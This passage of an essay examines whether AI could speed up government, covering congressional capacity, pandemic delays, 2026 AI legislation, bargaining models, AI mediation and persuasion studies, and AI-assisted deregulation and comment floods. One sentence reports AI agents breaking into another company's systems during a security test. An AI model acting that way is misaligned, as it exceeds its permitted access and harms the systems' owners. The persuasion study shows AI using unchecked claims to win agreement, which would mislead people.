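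The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that lawmakers and traders have equally limited attention. A member of Congress has to follow every subject from farming to nuclear weapons, whereas a trader can specialize in one industry. If lawmakers are more overloaded, some of what looks like friction is a shortage of attention, and AI might relieve it. Kurtosis shows that laws tend to change rarely and then a lot, which fits how quickly the emergency laws passed, but it doesn't measure how long any particular law waited.

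### A smaller staff in Congress

The best argument that Congress lacks labor is the decline in its staff. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut the staff of House committees by about a third. Congress also stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science and technology since the 1970s. Committee staffs have stayed well below their earlier size, while the subjects they cover have become more complicated. Members who lack their own experts rely more on party leaders and lobbyists and may not notice a problem until somebody brings it to them.

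Research on budgets supports the idea that capacity matters. Epp and Baumgartner (2017), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Budget Punctuations*, found that complex policy areas were more likely to see extreme changes in spending. Higher institutional capacity generally went with more stability. One explanation is that a capable government notices problems early and adjusts a little each year instead of all at once. If that's right, the long waits and sudden jumps happen partly because governments lack attention that staff or AI could supply. But these findings are about spending, and steadier budgets don't necessarily mean faster laws.

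Congress has also passed major laws with its reduced staff. In 2009 and 2010 it enacted a stimulus package, a health care reform and new financial regulation, and the political scientist Norman Ornstein compared its record to that of the 1960s. Over the period Binder studied, deadlock tended to rise, while congressional staff grew for decades and then shrank. More staff would probably help Congress notice problems and write better bills. There is less evidence that more staff would speed up the final vote on a bill that divides the parties.

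### What the pandemic record shows

Much of what went wrong in 2020 had already come up in government exercises. In 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a flu pandemic and showed how poorly hospitals and care homes would cope. The same year it ran Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of the coronavirus that causes MERS, and participants raised questions about protective equipment, contact tracing and quarantine. In 2019 an American exercise called Crimson Contagion simulated a flu outbreak that started in China, and participants were unsure which agency was in charge.

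The weaknesses were therefore already known. British officials had not finished acting on the lessons, partly because departments had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparing for a no-deal Brexit. Extra staff or AI could have given departments the capacity to do both, but leaders also chose which work to put off.

The causes of delay were more mixed in the first British lockdown. The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2025 that the government had done too little too late, and called February 2020 a lost month. Britain could test few people, so officials underestimated how far the virus had spread. A better estimate depended on laboratories as well as analysts. But the reports from China and Italy were alarming enough to justify urgent preparation, and ministers were slow to act on them. Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the lockdown on March 23.

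By the autumn, it was much clearer what the virus would do. On September 21 the government's scientific advisers proposed a short lockdown to stop cases from rising. Johnson decided against it, and a national lockdown began only on November 5, more than six weeks later. The delay came from his unwillingness to accept the harm a lockdown would do. In Shulman's counterfactual, a trusted AI adviser might have shortened the delay. This is partly plausible, because Johnson had also heard from scientists who opposed a lockdown, so he had to decide whom to believe as well as how much economic damage to accept. Better forecasts might have settled whom to believe.

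The US government's own COVID-19 test was faulty, but until February 29, 2020, regulators did not let qualified laboratories use their own tests while waiting for approval. Laboratories outside the federal government had the knowledge and much of the capacity needed for testing. The delay came from a rule that made sense in ordinary times, and officials could have relaxed it earlier.

Operation Warp Speed suggests that thinking may take up little of a long process. Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within about two days. Regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18, about 340 days after the sequence was released, so an instant design would have saved just those two days. The design was that quick only because researchers had already done a great deal of thinking during years of work on related viruses.

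Most of the remaining time went into testing the vaccine on people and learning how to mass-produce it. Warp Speed shortened this by paying for production early, which was possible only because the government was willing to lose the money if the vaccines failed. The program also supplied staff to manage contracts and deliveries, but it could not make trial participants catch the disease sooner. Regulators then took about three weeks to authorize each of the first two vaccines.

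Once vaccine doses were available, the problem became the capacity to administer them. Vaccinations in the first weeks fell far short of the government's target because state health departments, still handling the pandemic, lacked the staff to organize clinics and appointments as well. Congress approved most of the money for this work only in late December, in the relief law that the parties had been arguing about since May. So the staff shortage resulted partly from the delay in reaching agreement.

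### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. By mid-September members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published by Roll Call the same day as Solender's article, described consensus as elusive and the president as still opposed to regulation. Congress had drafts with support from both parties, but its leaders had not agreed to vote on them.

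The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had enough staff and had written its safety rules. Members introduced it in the Senate on September 23 and in the House a day later, and both versions went to committee. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would give agencies time, but it needs more political agreement than most of the other bills.

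On September 29, within three months of OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies announced a voluntary accord at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. A voluntary accord needs only its signers' consent, and they can accept it more easily because nobody can enforce it in court. This helps explain why it could come so much sooner than a law.

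The administration's later steps were also quick, and mostly concerned the government's own organization. On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead Super Intelligence Force, which will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A Justice Department memo of October 13 set up a separate task force, which the department announced on November 5. It will coordinate investigations and prosecutions and advise on proposals that avoid "burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Neither body needed a vote in Congress, and neither by itself gives AI developers new safety duties. Some of their work could address a shortage of capacity by keeping separate offices from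 duplicating or obstructing each other's cases.

The US government acted faster on chip exports than on safety rules. Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling restricted Nvidia chips, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Commerce put the company on its trade blacklist 25 days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The department has said it followed proper procedure, and officials may have received new evidence. But they already knew a good deal about the company, so public pressure probably explains some of the speed.

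In September Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, and others introduced a Senate bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the energy costs of data centers. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill still needed a final Senate vote after amendments, and then House approval. But the Senate, with the same staff, had moved it through a major vote in about two months while the bills on AI safety waited. Wiblin thinks some safety measures could also win 70 or more Senate votes, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft. He suggests attaching others to laws that Congress has to pass anyway, as members of both parties were trying to do with chip restrictions in the annual defense bill.

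The November elections changed who has to agree to a bill, though the new Congress doesn't meet until January. By December 1 the Democrats had won at least 259 House seats, so overriding a veto there would take up to 31 Republican votes. Lau and colleagues also describe disputes within the new majority. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own committees' authority. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a bill on the most powerful AI models to require more incident reports and audits, and its Republican co-author had not accepted the changes. Redrafting the bill takes work, but keeping both authors' support may be harder.

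More than two dozen House members in the new Congress, from both parties, have formed a group on AI safety that plans to assess incidents quickly, drawing on contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. The group could help Congress notice problems and understand the next incident sooner, even if it does little to produce the votes for a law.

States can act without waiting for Congress, and several signed AI laws in 2026 with duties that start in 2027 or 2028. New York's legislature passed a law on the developers of the most powerful AI models in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed it that December, and the state finished writing the changes into law in 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, about eighteen months after the legislature first passed it. Reaching agreement with the governor took about six of those months. The state chose to wait the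 other twelve, which gives companies and officials time to prepare. AI could help them prepare sooner, but only the legislature and the governor can move the date.

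## Whether more analysis and negotiation can produce agreement

Much of the dispute over government speed is about whether more thinking can shorten the wait for agreement. In the invented 48-month rule, this wait accounts for 16 of the 24 months that unlimited staff can't remove. Shulman expects trusted advice to end many such waits. But in the water system Fukuyama describes, the opponents mostly understand their own interests already.

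Governments often fail to adopt policies that economists think would make the country richer. The usual explanation had been that the losers have more political power than the winners. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) used an economic model to show that a reform can also fail when most voters would gain from it, because some of the future winners don't know that they will win.

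### Voters who can't tell whether they will gain

Suppose 100 voters are deciding whether to cut tariffs on imports. Forty of them work in export industries and will surely gain 10 each. The other 60 work in industries that the tariffs protect. If the tariffs fall, 20 of these will do well in new jobs and gain 10 each, while 40 will lose 10 each. The country as a whole gains 200. Everyone knows these totals, but none of the 60 knows which group he will be in, so each of them works out his average result:

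(20 × 10 − 40 × 10) ÷ 60 = −3.3

All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails 60 to 40. If analysts could tell each worker how he would fare, the 20 who would gain would switch sides and the reform would pass 60 to 40, even though no one's interests or values had changed.

Analysis can also eliminate a majority in favor of reform. Suppose that under a different reform 40 voters will surely lose, and that of the other 60, 20 will gain 20 each and 40 will lose 5 each. If none of the 60 know which group they are in, each expects to gain 3.3 on average, so they all vote in favor. Once they know who gains, the 40 losers among them join the 40 who were already opposed, and the majority is against the reform. If the sure losers lose less than 5 each, the country would still have been better off with it.

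| Reform | What the 60 uncertain voters know | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Only the totals | 40 | 60 |
| First | Their own result | 60 | 40 |
| Second | Only the totals | 60 | 40 |
| Second | Their own result | 20 | 80 |

If voters adopt a harmful reform, they find out how it affects them and can repeal it. But if they reject a beneficial one, they learn nothing, so they have no reason to vote differently the next time. Fernandez and Rodrik concluded that uncertainty about how a reform will affect voters favors the status quo.

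An accurate forecast could end that deadlock, even if it weren't perfect. Suppose an AI system divides the 60 workers into 30 who will probably do well and 30 who probably won't, and 16 of the 20 future winners are in the first group. Workers in that group each have a 53 percent chance of gaining, so on average they come out slightly ahead and vote for the reform, which passes 70 to 30.

How much AI could help depends on whether the missing facts exist yet. In the model, a worker finds out how well he can do in a new industry only after he has paid to retrain for it. An AI system that had analyzed thousands of similar careers could reduce his uncertainty, but some of it would remain until he tried the work. He would also have to trust the forecast, which may come from people who want the reform.

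Fernandez and Rodrik pointed to Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. In each case an authoritarian government opened the country to trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the policy's strongest defender. That fits their model, since few owners could have known in advance whether their firms would thrive. But a later comment on their paper, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), offers a different reason why reforms last. People move into the activities that a reform rewards and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it at the start with full knowledge of its effects. On that account, a perfect forecast would not have won the owners over, because their interests changed only after the reform.

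### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Rivals can also find it easier to agree while they don't know who will win. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise now that whichever builds superintelligent AI first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one has won, it no longer has a reason to share. They think the same applies within a country. Almost every American might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who can see that they are about to become very powerful will resist limits on their power.

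The voters in the tariff example care only about their average result, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on rivals preferring a safe share to a gamble. To see how much room this preference leaves for a deal, suppose each rival values a share at its square root, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. A rival whose chance of winning is *p* will then accept any guaranteed share above *p*².

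| Stronger rival's chance of winning | Least it accepts | Least the weaker rival accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Better forecasts could prevent a deal that was possible while both sides were guessing, because there is less to bargain over when the winner is easier to predict. But rivals may be overconfident. If each thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each will demand 64 percent of what is at stake, and no split can satisfy both. A forecast they both trusted would make a deal possible by showing that the odds were even. So whether better forecasts help or hurt depends on what the rivals believed beforehand.

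### AI brokers

Some deals that would benefit both sides never happen. The parties may not discover the deal, negotiating may take more effort than the deal is worth, or each may be afraid to reveal what it would accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help with all of these problems. A large workforce of AI brokers could look for deals that people would otherwise miss. And because a developer can make an AI system forget, two AI delegates could tell each other everything, agree on terms, and keep no record except the deal.

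In Fukuyama's water example, suppose the union would accept a job guarantee of five years and the city would offer up to eight. The union demands twelve, the city offers three, and the talks stall for months. Delegates that knew both limits could agree on six years within seconds. If the delegates then forgot those limits, a side that had told the truth would be protected, but the union could still gain by pretending to be tougher than it is, as in a war of attrition.

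In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier describes a much wider use of AI bargaining. He leads a policy team at the AI company Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbor could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. The neighbor might pay the polluter to stop, or accept payment for putting up with the smoke. Such deals are rare because people have to spend time and money finding each other, negotiating and enforcing the result. Economists call these transaction costs, and Krier thinks AI agents could cut most of them.

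In his version, everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. A family whose child has asthma sets a price for diesel trucks to enter its street, and each truck's agent decides whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbor is in labor, everyone's agents drop the price so that she can get to the hospital. Rules on noise and street use would adjust as people's needs changed, instead of waiting for "a city-council vote five years from now". This could make government faster without anyone having to persuade veto players, because payments would replace the decisions they can block.

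Krier's agents would also address the tariff problem. Fernandez and Rodrik observed that every reform that raises efficiency would pass if something turned the strength of people's preferences into outcomes at no cost. Voters in their model can't express how strongly they feel, because a vote counts the same whether the voter stands to lose 1 or 100.

When a negotiation involves many people, any one of them can hold out for a huge payment. Krier suggests that homeowners negotiating with a developer each enter the lowest price they would accept, and that their software then makes a single offer at a common price. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, but if every owner has to consent, the one with the highest minimum sets the price and can gain by overstating that minimum, provided the developer still accepts. He also proposes a fee on very high claims and a rule that owners who block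 a project must compensate the people who would have benefited. Some authority would first have to adopt these rules, and homeowners who want to keep their veto would have reason to oppose them.

Krier accepts that agents can't decide who starts with which rights, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He would leave that collective choice to democratic institutions, though he calls them slow and dysfunctional and hopes agents will improve them. He also gives the state the job of preventing catastrophes, because nobody can put a price on the release of an engineered virus. So easier bargaining might settle many small local disputes, but legislatures and agencies would still have to set the rules on dangerous technology, and rapid technological change would make those decisions the most urgent.

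So far these are mostly predictions. Obadia (2026), in a research plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, writes that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs and envisions agents that negotiate and verify on people's behalf. *The Coasean Singularity?* makes a similar forecast about digital markets, where buyers and sellers can usually rely on existing property rights and courts. Krier also mentions research which found that users want a negotiating agent to share their tactics, their ethical limits and the reputation they hope to project. Even if an agent can close a deal in a second, its user may still need time to decide whether it bargained as she would have.

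### Promises that those in power can break

In the first tariff example, the 60 winners gain 600 and the 40 losers lose 400. If each winner paid 8 into a fund that gave each loser 12, everyone would gain 2. The 60 uncertain workers would have nothing to fear, and everyone would vote for the reform. But afterward the winners would be a majority and could vote to stop paying. Workers who foresee this will reject the reform, even though the arithmetic is right and everybody understands it. Fernandez and Rodrik thought this temptation could limit the use of compensation to win support.

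Voters may also reject a reform because they expect a later majority to reverse it. Suppose retraining costs a worker 8 and brings her 5 a year while the reform lasts. She gains only if it lasts at least two years, so she may oppose a reform that she would have supported if she could count on it lasting.

Economists discuss this kind of problem in terms of the political Coase theorem. *The Political Coase Theorem* defines it as the claim that without transaction costs, people should agree on efficient policies however bargaining power is divided among them. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu asked why politics doesn't work this way. As Krier summarizes his answer, people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later, because nobody outside the state can enforce a contract with the state. For example, a legislature that wants to break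 a promise can often change the law that a court would apply.

*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory test of the idea. Participants reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves. This held even when only some of them could make commitments, and when using the commitments meant transferring political power. A laboratory game has far lower stakes than real politics, but the result suggests that adding a means of commitment can produce agreement where bargaining alone does not.

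Rapid shifts in power make promises harder to trust. Suppose a ruling party and a rising rival have 50 to divide in each of two years. If the ruling party fights now, it gets 60 of the total 100, its rival gets 20, and the fight destroys the rest. If it shares power instead, it can get at most all 50 this year and only 5 next year, when the rival will be much stronger. That totals 55, so the ruling party fights. Both would prefer a deal that gave the ruling party 15 next year, but the rival would have no reason to honor it by then. If power shifted more slowly and the ruling party could still expect 20 next year, sharing power would bring it 70 and it would not fight. A technology that quickly changes who is strong could therefore prevent agreements when they are most needed, however good the negotiators are.

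### Whether verification would help

MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that technology will make promises easier to trust. They write that every major country would probably prefer a world where nobody develops biological weapons, but that a ban is very hard to verify and enforce. They suggest that surveillance designed to protect privacy could show whether a country is complying without exposing its other secrets. Two countries could also build their automated armies so that they can't break a treaty, or give a neutral "treaty bot" the job of enforcing it.

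Verification helps most when the danger is secret cheating. If each side could detect within days that the other had broken a limit on AI training, both could accept the limit, knowing they could drop it if the other cheated. That might shorten a negotiation in which both sides already want the limit but neither dares to go first.

In the tariff example, the winners break their promise openly, by voting in public to stop the payments. Krier argues that openness makes it politically damaging for those in power to take what they have promised to leave alone, and that automated audits could strengthen the institutions that restrain them. Openness and audits would deter a minister who fears the voters, but they do less when most voters gain from breaking the promise.

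Something would then have to force the winners to pay. A government can sometimes pay compensation before a reform, but not in the tariff example, because nobody yet knows who the losers are. An automated fund could pay them as they appear, if the legislature couldn't empty it. But to set up such a fund, the legislature would have to give up the power to switch it off, and one that isn't willing to keep its promises may not be willing to do that either. Countries with automated armies would face a similar difficulty, since each would have to be sure that the other's systems contained no hidden exceptions.

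A commitment that nobody can break has drawbacks. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such agreements could last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret them, and that a country could use the same tools to make an irrevocable threat. Voters would also lose the chance to change their minds, which is part of what makes an elected government's decisions acceptable to the losing side. MacAskill and Moorhouse say advanced AI could make these tools possible. Countries would also need to agree to install them, which could take years.

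### Statements that people endorse

Experiments have tested more directly whether AI can help people with opposing views find common ground. The best known, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, had 5,734 participants. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach understanding by talking.

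Participants in small groups each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many statements for the group, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system then used the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election. The group ranked a few of the top statements, criticized the winner and ranked revised versions. Each question took about 15 minutes.

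Just over 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Participants also rated the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterward. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the British public, groups moved in the same direction on certain topics.

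The AI wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, but this saves only the mediator's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention becomes the limit. In that project, AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, much as Hall's delegates would.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, cite the change in how the United States allocates donated kidneys as the kind of consultation they would like to speed up. Patients, doctors and advocates debated the trade-offs over many rounds of feedback. Both doctors and patient groups praised the resulting formula, which weighs ten factors, but the process took 20 years. An AI mediator could have saved a lot of time if the participants spent much of those 20 years searching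 for a compromise, but it would have saved little if they mostly waited for meetings, data or official approval.

Those researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, wrote that there had been much speculation but relatively little empirical work on how well such tools perform. They also wrote that several steps remain before the tools can be used in public decisions. The 2024 experiment is old for an AI study, and current models may well mediate better. The larger uncertainty is whether the method works outside an experiment, when participants have something to lose.

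The participants in 2024 had nothing at stake, because nobody had to carry out or pay for the statements they endorsed. A group might unanimously agree that water charges should be fair and protect poor households, then split over a proposed charge of $9 a month. Wide endorsement doesn't commit the finance minister to anything, but it might show a nervous politician that a compromise is safer than she feared, or give negotiators a text to start from.

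Some critics doubt that a mediator should aim for consensus at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an argument by a scholar named Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not want to steer deliberation toward consensus. Another critic, Palomo Hernández, argues that the choice of what a system optimizes already contains a view of what deliberation is for. In the Habermas Machine, for example, the designers choose how to combine the rankings, and a different rule would give minorities more or less influence. (In the experiment, the first statements represented majority and minority views roughly in proportion, but the revised ones gave the minority extra weight.)

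### Persuasion

AI can also produce agreement by changing what people want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in typed conversations. In the main studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured the change against that of people who chatted about something unrelated. The human persuaders included debating champions, who had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

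| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, compared with about 21 pence for the AI.

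The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. These results count against a simple version of Shulman's hope that better analysis will win people over, because false claims seem to have persuaded people about as well as true ones under these conditions.

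Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the lasting influence of persuasive AI may depend on how often people talk to it.

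The study is weaker evidence about the people whose consent a law requires. Its participants were strangers to their persuaders, had volunteered for an online study and lost nothing by changing an answer. A union leader or a committee chair knows the subject well and is accountable to other people. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The researchers caution that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better against AI than the persuaders they tested.

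A government could still use such a system to win support for a decision it has already made. Suppose a council has settled on a water charge of $9 a month and has an AI talk to every household in the weeks before a vote. The AI is manufacturing agreement, because the households' views don't affect the charge. The council would be finding agreement if it instead used an AI mediator to look for a charge and protections that most households would accept, and was willing to change its plan. The two can be hard to tell apart, because mediation can also change people's views, as it did in the Habermas Machine experiment. A reasonable test is whether the households' objections could have changed the proposal.

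Manufactured agreement could speed up government, since a majority only has to last until the vote. But the council would have to collect the charge for years after most of the persuasion had worn off. Households that found they were worse off would be in the same position as the voters who passed the second tariff reform without knowing how it would affect them, and they could vote to repeal the charge.

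## What happens to the total time when officials and objectors both use AI

Households that oppose the $9 water charge can use AI too. While the council's system talks to them one by one, another system can write their objections, document requests and a legal challenge at almost no cost. An agency that reports how quickly it now writes drafts has measured only part of the process. The figure that matters is the time until a decision takes effect and stays in effect. Most figures US officials have given for AI in rulemaking cover a single step or are targets.

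### A draft in 20 minutes

ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department wants Google's Gemini model to help it get from an idea to a complete draft rule, ready for White House review, in 30 days. According to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026), the department's general counsel said getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. Officials there apparently believe AI can do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing a rule.

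The 20 minutes covers one step, and the 30 days covers more. OSHA's workplace safety standards give an idea of how much time the 30 days could save. If the 54 months before an average OSHA proposal shrank to one and everything afterward took as long as before, a standard would take 40 months instead of 93. That overstates the saving, because officials spend some of the 54 months visiting worksites, and the 30 days end before the White House starts its review. Ascher points out that after proposing a rule, an agency must take public comments, which can number in the hundreds of thousands, and justify the final rule in a document that often runs to hundreds of pages. Courts may check that document closely for errors of fact and logic.

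The 30-day figure is also a goal. A fair test would compare similar rules from before and after the department adopted Gemini, and it must include rules that the department abandoned or courts overturned, since haste is most likely to produce these.

Other agencies use AI after they propose a rule. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that agencies are developing tools to sort public comments. The CDC already uses generative AI to analyze them, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. These tools may save many hours of reading, but they shorten the process only if the reading was delaying it.

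### A plan to repeal 100,000 rules

The largest attempt so far to speed up government with AI was a plan to remove rules. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led until May 2025, built an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". According to a Washington Post report reproduced in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, the tool was supposed to analyze about 200,000 federal rules and find those that the law no longer required. DOGE expected to find about 100,000 and wanted them repealed by January 20, 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration. Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations* reported that agencies had until September 2025 to complete their lists of rules to cut. To meet the January deadline, the government would have had to repeal nearly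 500 rules a day from July 1, the date on DOGE's presentation.

It came nowhere near that. In December 2025 the White House reported 646 deregulatory actions, whether or not they involved AI, in the administration's first eight months. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that 428 of them concerned guidance documents, policy letters and internal materials. Only 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains binding rules, and most of those removed text that was already obsolete. The Agriculture Department, for example, took credit for cutting rules on tobacco programs that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier.

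One action can remove several rules, so the 218 can't be compared directly with 100,000, and the count stops about four months before DOGE's deadline. But the pace afterward was not much better. Agencies published 862 final rules of every kind in the first four months of 2026, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deregulation by the numbers* (2026). Even if each had repealed ten old rules, the total would be under 9,000. Nobody seems to have published an exact count of the rules removed, but the number is evidently a small fraction of the target.

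Part of the delay came from checking the AI's work. At the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which was the test case, staff had to review the AI's recommendations and mark where they disagreed. The Daily Beast quotes one who said the AI had made several errors, including about whether a rule's wording went beyond the statute. DOGE also pitched a tool called SweetREX to the department. Released documents that FedScoop obtained describe a process in which AI would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each housing rule, attorneys would review the recommendations, and staff would make the final decision. Skerry writes in *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* that SweetREX was also meant to draft the repeals and analyze the comments on them, but that it was still in development in August 2025 and it is unclear whether the department ever used it.

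A faster review would have left most of the procedure in place. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration’s First Year with RegStats* notes that an agency can remove a rule only by the same procedure it followed to issue it, normally a proposal, public comments and a reasoned final rule. The Trump administration has tried to skip the comments by claiming good cause, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump slashed rulemaking in 2025. The hard part starts in 2026* reports "limited results" so far.

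People also disagreed about which rules to repeal. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that SweetREX's developers programmed it to target rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited business innovation or used race-based classifications. Many people and some companies want to keep some of those rules. The GW center points out that established firms can benefit from costly rules that keep new competitors out. DOGE has since disbanded, although one of its former staff now directs work on AI and deregulation at the White House budget office. No one knows how much of the shortfall each obstacle explains.

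The administration issued 43 economically significant final rules in its first year, compared with 70 in Biden's first year and 54 in Obama's. Dan Goldbeck of the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, told Government Executive (2026) that this slowdown was perhaps more significant than outright repeal. But an agency needs no analysis to stop proposing rules, and it usually doesn't have to consult the public, so the slowdown is poor evidence of what AI can do.

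### Cheap objections

The number of comments on federal rules was growing long before AI could write them. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026), Marcum and Paine, two former officials who handled such comments, counted those published on the government's main website. The average was about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. The increase came from a small but growing number of proposals that attracted large organized campaigns, not from agencies proposing more rules.

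Most of the last period came before anyone had a capable chatbot, so AI can't explain the growth. Older software could already produce fake comments in bulk. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received over 25 million comments on its internet rules through its own comment system, and 18 million of them were duplicates or fakes, according to Jensen's *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

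Official totals were also easy to inflate. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a question on the comment form that asked how many people a comment represented. The website added whatever number the user typed, up to 999,999, to the public total. Marcum and Haddad used the question to raise the count on a land management proposal from 310 to over a million. In 2026, reporters wrote that a proposal on federal grants had drawn 500,000 comments, but the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the website removed the question on September 4, so a jump in a total before then may not mean that more comments were submitted.

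In June 2025 the agency that regulates air quality around Los Angeles received more than 20,000 comments against two proposed rules on gas appliances. A Los Angeles Times investigation found that a political consultant with ties to the gas industry had organized them through CiviClick, a platform that uses AI to generate comments, according to the newspaper's opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026). Agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and most of those who answered said they had not sent anything. The agency's board rejected both rules.

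The opinion piece attributes that result to the flood of comments, but the gas industry had strongly opposed the rules and the agency had already weakened them, so the board might have rejected them anyway. If the comments did affect the vote, they did so more by making board members less willing to support the rules than by giving staff extra reading. Checking the senders' identities before the vote might have helped with that, but software that sorts comments wouldn't have.

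Many of the extra objections will be genuine. Chen (2026) reports in the news article *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* that complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, had risen fivefold by September 2026. Chen attributes this to ordinary people who now use AI to file. The count alone can't establish that, but it's plausible that some of them always had a grievance and never had the time to write it up. Either way, the complaints go into a queue. If an office was busy half the time and then received five times as many complaints, it would have to work more than two and a half times as fast to stop the queue from growing without end.

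Lawsuits could add more delay than comments, which only give officials more to read. A court can block a rule for years, as happened to the 2015 rule on protected waters. AI makes it cheaper to search a long rule for mistakes and draft a complaint about them, so people who couldn't afford to sue may start to. With the same number of judges, cases could then take longer.

### Longer analysis

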